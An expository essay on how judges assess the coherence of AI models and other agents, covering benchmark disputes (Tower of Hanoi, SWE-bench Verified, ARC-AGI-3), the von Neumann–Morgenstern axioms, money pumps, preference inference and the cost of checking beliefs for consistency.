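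In their last study, Waytz and colleagues also found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, a later review, concludes that the relationship may go in both directions. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning*, a paper on robots, people who attribute goals and intentions to a machine assume that it will be rational, predictable and consistent. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person may therefore be more struck by its lapses than someone who thinks of it as software.

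### When a failure should not count

Judges can also go wrong by treating a failed test as proof that an ability is missing. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance, or how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, from competence, or its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has the competence but performs badly. Psychologists routinely make this allowance for people. According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who evaluate language models almost always use the distinction only to discount the models' successes.

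Researchers found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, so the original result had come partly from the unequal preparation.

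*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A judge with this bias may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, which leads some judges to deny that a model has an ability if it solves the problem in a way humans don't. Applied to coherence, this second bias would mean calling an agent disorganised because its steps are unfamiliar.

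A model can fail at something it is competent to do for several reasons. The test may demand an extra skill, the model may have too little computation available before it must answer, or one process inside the model may interfere with another. For example, researchers found that some small networks trained on a form of arithmetic had learned a general method that worked, but answers memorised earlier in training still interfered with it.

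This last kind of excuse may show that the network had the ability, but it also counts against the model's coherence. Two mechanisms that pull towards different answers are a clear example of an agent's parts working against one another, which is what the capability explanation predicts.

A sympathetic judge can make the opposite mistake and always find something other than the model to blame. Millière and Rathkopf warn against replacing one bias with the other. Their discussion suggests that an extra demand in a test excuses a failure only if it actually makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can disagree about whether the second condition is met. Language models did well at puzzles that involved continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. The models' defenders replied that the shuffled version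 requires counting, which the models were poor at and which is not part of reasoning by analogy. People also have to count in the shuffled version, though it seems to trouble them less.

Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to see what caused a failure. This also requires care, because a pattern that looks meaningful may have little effect on what the model does.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

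*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. They also wrote shorter chains of reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them. The researchers took the results as a sign of limits in the models' reasoning.

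*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some starting positions in another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. A model's failure on those positions shows only that the test was flawed.

The other main complaint was about the length of the answers. A full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which even at five tokens (short chunks of text) a move would take more than 160,000 tokens to write out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported preliminary tests in which several models were asked instead for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, and wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens. It also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires only a trivial decision.

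Length limits cannot explain the failures with smaller stacks, however. The eight-disc solution has 255 moves, which fits easily within the limits, yet the models typically made their first error around move 40. With ten discs, the first error usually came within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves. Shojaee and colleagues gave these figures in reply to the objection and removed stacks of more than 12 discs from the experiment.

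The part of the finding that still holds is that models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure step by step, even when they could write a program to do it. It is less clear that this was a failure of reasoning. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the five-disc puzzle about 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time. An observer might conclude from this sudden drop that the solver had reached the limit of its understanding, even though its error rate per move had not changed.

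The programs, however, are not conclusive evidence of understanding. The Tower of Hanoi is a stock programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the solution. The slips also matter, because following a rule for 255 steps is part of what we normally mean by acting consistently. A person who explained the rule perfectly and then broke it at step 40 would get little credit for the explanation. Both the test and the model had flaws, and any readers who took either side's scores as a measure of general reasoning were mistaken.

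### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

The case against the benchmark is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem. By early 2026 the best score was rising more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures.

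OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a particular detail of the solution. One problem, for example, could be passed only by a program containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

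If a model fixed the fault but failed such a flawed test, a judge relying on the result would think the model jagged, since it would seem to solve hard problems and fail easier ones. The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If models could pass them only by luck or prior knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the best scores of the time. The engineers found no serious flaw in the other 56 audited problems, so o3's trouble with those was probably due to its own limitations.

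Scores depended a good deal on prior knowledge. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. The benchmark therefore underrated models on some problems and overrated them on others, and some of this unevenness came from which projects a model remembered.

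OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but here it also gave evidence that its models' successes were inflated. An earlier, smaller issue was that models were not all tested on the same set of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems, and notes that developers had tested GPT-5 on 477 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Changing benchmarks did not end the difficulty. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

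### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can change its benchmark score enormously, even when nothing is wrong with the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the benchmark on the same day, 62.7% and, with a custom adapter, 99.9%.

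The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the lower one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

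The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, so its low scores on the benchmark puzzled OpenAI's staff. When they let it keep its reasoning and condense its earlier work, its scores tripled. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

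The Standard harness was not clearly unfair, even though models lose their earlier reasoning while a human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. By the conditions above, this loss certainly makes performance worse, but it is less clearly separate from the ability being tested. Learning a new game includes deciding what to remember, and a model that keeps poor notes has a real weakness that would affect any long job where it had to rely on them. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all face the same conditions. The higher score is probably more useful for predicting what Astra will do inside OpenAI's own software.

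People misreading the scores caused some of the confusion. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the model made a large difference as well as the harness. Even if Sol's score had tripled, it would still have been below 25%, which suggests that the test conditions accounted for only part of its trouble with the games.

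## What behaviour alone can prove about consistency

Many disputes about benchmarks are about who decided what counted as a right answer. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, seems to avoid such disputes because its standard of consistency only compares an agent's choices with one another. If a judge could apply this standard using observed behaviour alone, they could show that an agent was inconsistent without understanding the agent.

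### The four axioms

The best-known version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry.) Elliott Thornley (2023), posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms that the agent's preferences must satisfy:

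- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing both options with the same third option does not reverse a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin toss for an apple or nothing to a coin toss for a pear or nothing.
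- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

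Suppose an animal likes berries best, then nuts, then water. We can set the utility of berries at 1 and of water at 0, then offer the animal a choice between nuts for certain and a gamble that gives berries with probability *p* and water otherwise. If it switches to the gamble when *p* passes 0.6, nuts have a utility of 0.6. The animal should then prefer nuts to the gamble when *p* is 0.5, and the gamble to nuts when *p* is 0.7. If it does otherwise while its preferences stay the same, it has broken an axiom.

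### The money pump

The usual argument for the axioms is that a money pump can exploit an agent that breaks them, like the man who paid to swap tea, juice and coffee. Suppose a traveller likewise pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

No fixed values for the three cities can explain this. Let *f*, *j* and *b* be the values she places on being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and let *c* be the value of $50 to her. She pays for a move only if she gains more than it costs, so

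*j* − *f* > *c*, *b* − *j* > *c*, and *f* − *b* > *c*.

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 3*c*, so all three can hold only if zero is greater than 3*c*. The fee matters because someone who was indifferent between the cities might travel round them for free but wouldn't pay to do it.

The pump also works against some other violations of transitivity. In the discussion below Thornley's post, a commenter imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B, pays another for A, then accepts a dollar to take C back. It ends up with C again and one dollar less.

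### A cycle that thirst explains

The axioms describe the preferences an agent holds at a single moment, mostly over hypothetical alternatives, but an observer sees actual choices made over time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

Suppose a biologist offers an animal two things at a time. It picks berries over nuts, nuts over water, and water over berries. On paper, this is a cycle like the traveller's. But the biologist also noted when the animal last drank. It had just drunk before the first two choices, and had gone all afternoon without water before the third. These utilities fit everything it did:

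| State | Berries | Nuts | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Thirsty | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The cycle has disappeared because "water" was really two outcomes, water when thirsty and water when not. The explanation also makes a prediction. If the biologist offers berries or water just after the animal has drunk, it should take the berries. If it keeps taking the water, the cycle is back and thirst cannot explain it. (Experiments with starlings have tested the same idea with hunger.)

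Without that extra test, the three choices are only weak evidence that thirst explains the apparent cycle. Three choices form a cycle only if they all occur in the same state, so any record that puts one of them in a different state will remove the cycle. If the wind blew from the east during the first two choices and from the west during the third, counting wind direction as part of the state would work just as well. We prefer thirst as an explanation because we already know, from evidence other than these choices, that thirsty animals value water more.

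Three choices can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Each of the three pairs can go either way, which gives eight possible patterns, and only two of these are cycles. An agent that chose at random would therefore appear transitive 75% of the time.

### Some utility function fits any behaviour

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's argument that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

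Such a function is easy to write down. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. Then let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the agent does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and 0 to anything else. This is true of a chess champion and of someone who pours her tea on the floor every morning. Saying that an agent maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit what its utility function may depend on.

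An obvious limit is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how the world got there. The traveller then counts as incoherent for making her circuit if she could have stayed put. If utility can depend on whole histories, she may like travelling in a circle, as people who pay for sightseeing tours do.

Ngo found this limit hard to defend. None of the theorems requires it, and it excludes some reasonable aims. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any single year does not determine whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

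The limit may not even apply to the traveller. When she returns to San Francisco, she is slightly older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, she is in a new state, so her three payments do not form a cycle, and no series of real choices could form one.

In daily life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think him inconsistent, although the second time he gets an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. Ngo argued that we choose to ignore the memory, and that nothing in the axioms stops an agent from caring about it a great deal. He concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to use the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness instead. He has since said that he is no longer confident that his definitions of coherence over states and over histories are useful,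 but that he stands by the overall argument.

Giving up the formal idea seems too drastic, since a biologist can say in advance that she will ignore sunburn. Shah's critics have mostly challenged what follows from his argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that agents face pressure to become more coherent. That claim is about how agents develop, and it does not give an observer a way to infer an agent's aims from its choices.

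### Separating aims from errors

An observer who prefers simple explanations would choose "she enjoys the ride" over a longer list of every journey the traveller has taken. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough to exclude contrived utility functions once we allow that the agent may make mistakes.

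They described an agent by two things that nobody can observe directly. Its reward function *R* scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. Its planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases. Together, *p* and *R* produce a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer must work back from π to *p* and *R*.

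Armstrong and Mindermann made the task as easy as they could by assuming that the observer perfectly knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations it never meets. No further experiment on the agent's behaviour could help such an observer. Even so, behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π.

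The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd accounts of the agent do very well on this measure:

| What the agent wants | How it plans | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what it does (1 point for that action, 0 for any other) | Picks the highest-scoring action | Flawless |
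| To avoid doing what it does (−1 for that action, 0 for any other) | Picks the lowest-scoring action | Defeats itself at every step |
| Nothing (0 for everything) | Follows π regardless | Has no aims to defeat |

Each of the three accounts requires a program for π and a few extra lines. Any correct account must also reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than these. A simplicity rule therefore ranks all three near the top, even though they disagree about whether the agent is coherent.

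Sensible accounts have a similar problem. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the opposite aims produce the same behaviour, and the program is hardly any longer. For example, we could explain a man who joins a gym every January and quits every February by saying that he wants to be fit but lacks willpower. An account on which he wants to be unfit, but plans as though he wanted to be fit, is almost as simple.

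These results depend on the programming language being "reasonable", meaning that a short program can perform operations such as reversing a sign. In a language designed to favour it, the sensible account could be the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured, but did not prove, that sensible accounts are longer than the absurd ones. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this conjecture. In support of it, they argued that a sensible account has to explain the strength of each bias, for example why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this, sometimes even with their own earlier opinions.

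The observer can reach an answer by making assumptions about the agent's aims or planning that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people choose rationally, so they risk treating every failure as intended. A looser assumption is that the agent usually picks better actions over worse ones but makes random slips. This excludes the man who wants to be unfit, but biases that push the same way every time will still mislead the observer. Some researchers therefore include particular biases in their models, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences.

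People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But assumptions that work well for judging humans may work badly for a crow or a language model, in which case the judges would agree with one another and still be wrong.

Looking inside an agent can help, because the same action can make sense under opposite aims. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that can lose only if Bob has the two missing tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and judge from his confidence that he probably will.

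If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that she calls when the cards give her more than a 50% chance of winning, or that she calls when Bob's manner suggests her chance is less than 50%. We would still have to know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. In practice we would watch her in other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but we would be relying on our usual assumptions about people.

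An odd-looking agent may be pursuing unfamiliar aims well or familiar aims badly. We cannot tell which from its behaviour alone, so we need other evidence to decide between the observer explanation and the capability explanation.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI safety have used the axioms to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. They claim that certain theorems imply that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They then argue that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid such strategies and so will maximise expected utility.

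Thornley argued that none of the theorems these writers cite supports the claim. Losses and dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. So the case depends on money-pump arguments, which need their own assumptions.

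Thornley concentrated on completeness. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. If she owned the egg, a trader might try to exploit her by swapping the album for it, then offering it back for the album and a dollar. If she accepted both trades, she would end up with the egg and a dollar less.

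She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley showed that this rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. When a commenter pointed out that the rule could go wrong after an unlucky gamble, he restricted it to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

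Several readers replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem. Thornley was happy for them to call it one, but said that the argument about advanced AI still needed a theorem that nobody had produced. Another critic claimed to produce it. The critic argued that a cycle of trades at a penny each would enforce transitivity, that incomparable goods could be swapped in whichever direction helped to complete a pump, and that the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley answered that the pump rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, and that the woman's rule blocks the swaps. The critic asked for a concrete example of behaviour that was incoherent but not dominated, and they did not reach agreement.

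A more awkward case for Thornley is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered just A or C, it sometimes takes C. Suppose that choosing C leads to offers to trade up to B and then to A, at a penny each. An agent that foresees these offers will choose A at once, even if that means paying a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but pointed out that the agent never settles for something worse than it could have had. He seems to be right that the cited theorems do not prove the claim, although agents with incomplete preferences may still be worse off in ways that his definition of a dominated strategy misses.

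The most useful objection for measurement was that decision theory deals only with behaviour, and that from outside, an agent following the rule will seem to have complete preferences. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We cannot predict whether it will stop until we specify which of the two it cares about.

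A preferential gap can also look like a cycle. On Monday the woman picks the egg over the album. On Tuesday she picks the album over the egg plus a dollar, and on Wednesday she picks the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. Her three choices form a cycle, but only Wednesday's expresses a preference. A trader who tried to profit from the cycle would fail if the woman followed the rule, because she would not accept the plain egg after giving up the egg plus a dollar.

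### What an observer has to add

To call an agent incoherent, then, an observer has to supply three things that the behaviour doesn't: a set of outcomes, a record of the agent's state, and a limit on the aims it may have. The biologist could define the outcomes as the items the animal receives, whatever the time of day or the order of the offers. She could record how long it has gone without food and water. She could allow the value of each item to depend on hunger and thirst but not on the wind.

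She also needs to repeat each choice within each state. Suppose that, soon after drinking, the animal picks berries over nuts, nuts over water and water over berries, each nine times out of ten. That is a cycle on her terms, and changes in thirst cannot explain it. If the animal instead splits each choice about evenly, it may be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and she can find out which by adding a berry to one side.

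She should settle all of this before she sees the results, for the same reason that a judge should fix an order of difficulty in advance. But the limits she chooses may be wrong. If they are too narrow, she will judge the animal incoherent for pursuing an aim she didn't think of, which is the mistake judges make according to the observer explanation. The limits also can't be so loose that no animal could fail.

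An experimenter can often restart an AI model from the same state, with no memory of the previous offer, which greatly weakens the objection that no agent faces the same choice twice. But she still has to decide which aims she can attribute to the model when judging whether its choices are consistent.

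## Why an agent that can do more might be less consistent

Even when observers cannot infer an agent's aims from its behaviour, they can ask how hard it would be for the agent to stay consistent. There are several reasons to think consistency gets harder as an agent knows and does more. If these reasons are sound, they support the capability explanation without relying on anyone's impression of the agent.

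### The cost of checking

Incoherence among beliefs depends on how they fit together, not on whether they match reality, as one contribution to *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, a debate among scholars from several fields, explains. An agent could therefore in principle find every contradiction among its beliefs without learning anything new about the world, but the number of comparisons required is an obstacle.

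An agent with *n* beliefs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check for consistency. That is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 beliefs and 49,995,000 for 10,000, so ten times as many beliefs make about a hundred times as many pairs. If an agent with 1,000 beliefs can check 100,000 pairs a day, it covers about 20% of them daily. An agent with 10,000 beliefs that can check ten times as many pairs a day covers only about 2%.

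Contradictions would then build up faster than beliefs. If one pair of beliefs in 100,000 is contradictory, the smaller agent starts with about 5 contradictions, and a day of comparing pairs at random leaves it with 4. The larger agent starts with about 500 and ends the day with 490. The smaller agent then has 4 contradictions for every 1,000 beliefs, and the larger one has 49.

Checking every pair of beliefs would still miss some conflicts, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do. An example is the beliefs that the bakery shuts at five on weekdays, that today is a weekday, and that the bakery will sell me a loaf at six today. There are about 166 million sets of three among 1,000 beliefs and 167 billion among 10,000. Looking for conflicts of every size is harder still. The most direct method is a truth table, which has a row for each combination of true and false, so each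 additional independent claim doubles its length. A table for 100 claims has about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Other methods are much faster in many practical cases, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, therefore defended a standard that real agents can meet, which he called minimal rationality. An agent has to remove some of its contradictions to count as having beliefs at all, but it doesn't have to remove all of them. He also used a well-known puzzle to show why the number of beliefs matters. Someone who says "at least some of my beliefs are false" makes her beliefs inconsistent, because they can no longer all be true. This would be absurd if she had only two beliefs and went on asserting both, but it is reasonable if she has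 an enormous number, since they very probably contain contradictions already and one more does little harm.

Many pairs of beliefs don't need checking, although the calculation with pairs assumes that they all do. The bakery's opening hours, for example, have no bearing on the melting point of lead. If we divide the 1,000 beliefs into 10 subjects of 100 each, and beliefs can conflict only within a subject, there are 49,500 pairs to check. With 10,000 beliefs in 100 subjects, there are 495,000. The larger agent then has ten times as many pairs to check, so with ten times the budget it can check the same share of them as the smaller agent.

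So the effort of checking becomes a problem only if the links between subjects multiply as the agent learns. It is hard to say how often this happens with factual beliefs. It seems more likely with plans, because they draw on the same limited time and money even when they are otherwise unrelated. The doctor's choir practice has no logical connection with her vegetables, but she can't spend the same evening on both.

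### Knowledge filed by subject

An agent that compares only related beliefs needs some way of finding them. Cherniak's account of how people do this starts from a standard model of human memory, in which a person can actively think about roughly six items at once and everything else stays in long-term memory. People can compare or combine beliefs only when those beliefs are active at the same time.

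If working memory holds six items, it can hold 15 pairs at a time. To bring every pair among 1,000 beliefs to mind, a person would have to fill her working memory at least 33,300 times, and for 10,000 beliefs, at least 3,333,000 times. Nobody does this, and we instead organise our beliefs by subject and search only the part that seems relevant.

Searching only one part of memory saves time, but an agent that does this rarely connects beliefs stored in different parts. In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame. He doesn't want to die, yet he holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Cherniak explains that Smith wanted light, so he searched his beliefs about sources of light, but the fact he needed was stored with his beliefs about starting fires.

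Experts make this kind of mistake too. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. They did not consider that the moulds might be releasing something that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak suggested that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory.

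It is simpler to say that Smith believed all along that the match was dangerous and failed to retrieve the belief than to say he didn't hold it at that moment. Denying that he held it would defend his consistency, but Cherniak thought this would commit us to a very odd picture of people. Smith uses matches to light bonfires, so he would have to lose the belief at the petrol tank and regain it at the next bonfire. Everyone who forgets to apply what they know would likewise have to lose and regain beliefs.

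Cherniak did not think that better organisation could eliminate such lapses. Large files take too long to search, while with small ones the agent is too likely to open the wrong one. If the files are few and almost sealed off from one another, the agent may start to seem like two people. The best arrangement is somewhere in between and still allows some contradictions. In his words, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." Smith's behaviour at the tank is self-defeating, even though the filing system that leads to it serves him well overall.

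Cherniak was explaining why any large memory needs compartments, and he didn't claim that inconsistency grows with knowledge. But it could if an agent's store of beliefs grows while its working memory does not, which is roughly what happens to a person who keeps studying. Engineers may be able to enlarge both in an artificial agent. An agent that can hold 60 items at once compares 1,770 pairs at a time, and could in principle check all the pairs among 10,000 beliefs in about 28,000 rounds, slightly fewer than the person with 1,000 beliefs needed. Fragmentation is therefore a better reason to expect inconsistency in knowledgeable people than in capable agents in general.

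The psychologist W. J. McGuire studied what he called the Socratic effect, in which people become more consistent merely because someone asks them to state their beliefs on related matters. A similar request can test whether poor retrieval caused an agent's contradiction. If the contradiction disappears once the agent has considered both beliefs together, poor retrieval probably caused it. The contradiction was still real, because the agent had to change its mind to remove it, and telling a judge more about the agent would not have been enough.

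### More options to choose from

One argument in the discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's post was that an agent's best possible performance rises faster than its typical performance as its options multiply. This could happen in a simple model where each option has a value chosen at random between 0 and 1, so that the best of *n* options is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. An agent that has 3 options and examines them all gets 0.75 on average, which is the most it could have got. A more capable agent that has 99 options but time to examine only 9 gets 0.9 on average, although its best option is worth 0.99 on average.

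The second agent does better than the first but falls further short of the best it could do. Missing a better option is not inconsistent in itself. But if the agent examines a new selection of 9 options each time, it will usually choose differently when the same situation recurs. It may choose A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday only because it examined different options.

Whether this happens depends on how well the agent's search keeps pace with its options. An agent that could examine 49 of the 99 would get 0.98 and come very close to its best. Any agent can also make itself more repeatable by sticking with an option that has worked before, but then it will never find a better one. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, researchers call the shortfall from the best course of action "regret". The upper limits they prove on regret usually rise with the number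 of actions and the length of time, but an agent may do much better than these limits.

### Simpler minds and the axioms of choice

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that simpler minds find it easier to satisfy the axioms of choice, the rules that supposedly protect an agent from a money pump. Zilhão recounts in *Cognition and Rationality* that research on animals had impressed him. In one study, chimpanzees played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, whereas people tend to reject low offers as unfair. Stanovich attributed the difference to the complexity of human minds rather than to people's limited powers of calculation, and he gave three reasons for thinking that complexity makes the axioms harder to follow.

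- **Contextual complexity.** People notice more of the circumstances of a choice. A guest may leave the last slice of cake on the plate but take one when there are two. The extra slice has reversed her choice between cake and no cake, which breaks a common rule of consistent choice. A pigeon would eat the cake both times.
- **Symbolic complexity.** People care about what an action stands for as well as what it brings them. Someone who turns down a low offer in the ultimatum game may be refusing an insult, and would happily pick up the same sum from the pavement.
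- **The strong evaluator struggle.** People judge their own desires. John prefers smoking to not smoking, but he would prefer to have the opposite preference. He may also reflect on the conflict and side with his wish to stop. An animal that wants things without evaluating its wants cannot be at odds with itself in this way.

Context and symbols seem to support the observer explanation at least as much as the capability explanation. The guest is consistent if we count "the last slice" as a different outcome from "a slice", just as the thirsty animal was consistent once we distinguished water when thirsty from water when not. Evans (2014) raised this doubt about Stanovich's conclusion in *Rationality and the illusion of choice*. People have many layers of goals, so they will not always choose what best serves the immediate goal a psychologist has in mind. One could argue that the psychologist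 has applied the wrong standard, and that the animals are no more rational than people.

John's case is different. If he buys cigarettes at noon and throws them away at night, he has wasted money however we describe the cigarettes. Evans traces such conflicts to two kinds of thinking. An older one, which we share with other animals, repeats what has brought rewards in the past, while a newer one imagines possible futures and sets goals for them. On this account, the ability to plan creates the conflict, because a creature that acted only on habit would have no plans to break. Of the three reasons, this one best supports the capability explanation. Stanovich's view also suggests a test on people: those who rely on quick intuition alone may choose more consistently than those who mix intuition with reflection.

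Zilhão rejected the comparison with animals. He drew on the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three things that people call rationality: having a connected set of beliefs and desires, choosing consistently, and behaving in ways that spread one's genes. Stanovich's argument depends on the assumption that the third normally produces the second, so that human inconsistency is an exception and human complexity must be the cause. But researchers have also found inconsistent preferences in animals, and have proposed plausible ways in which these might help the animals spread their genes. If they do, human inconsistency is not an exception that needs explaining.

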